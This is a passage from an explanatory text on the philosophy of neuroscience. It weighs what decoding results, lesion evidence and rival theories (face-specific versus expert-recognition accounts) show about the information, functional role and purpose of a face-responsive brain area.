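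| Purpose | The area responds to faces because doing so has helped people to recognise one another | None of these results directly; it needs evidence about learning or evolution |

The information sentence keeps everything the decoding showed. Its second half reports only that a decoder failed, which doesn't show that information about identity is absent. Favela and Machery quote a 2014 paper by Ghuman and colleagues, which says that recent studies had found information about individual faces in this same area. A paper saying that the area represents identity and another saying that it does not would seem to contradict each other, but they could both be right about what their decoders could do with their recordings.

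The strongest evidence for the functional role sentence is that damage to the area can impair face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. Even this evidence is about the whole area, not the particular pattern that the decoder reads.

The purpose sentence is the most speculative, and it has a serious alternative. Michael Tarr and Isabel Gauthier proposed in 2000 that the area is for making fine distinctions among things a person has learned to recognise expertly. Faces would then be the most common example, because nearly everyone is an expert on them. What counts as an error depends on which purpose is right. When a car enthusiast looks at a car, a strong response may be a false alarm if the area is for recognising faces, but correct if it is for expert recognition. The scans could be identical in both cases, so anyone who wants to say that the area misrepresented the car needs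 evidence about its purpose, as well as a theory of how purpose determines content.
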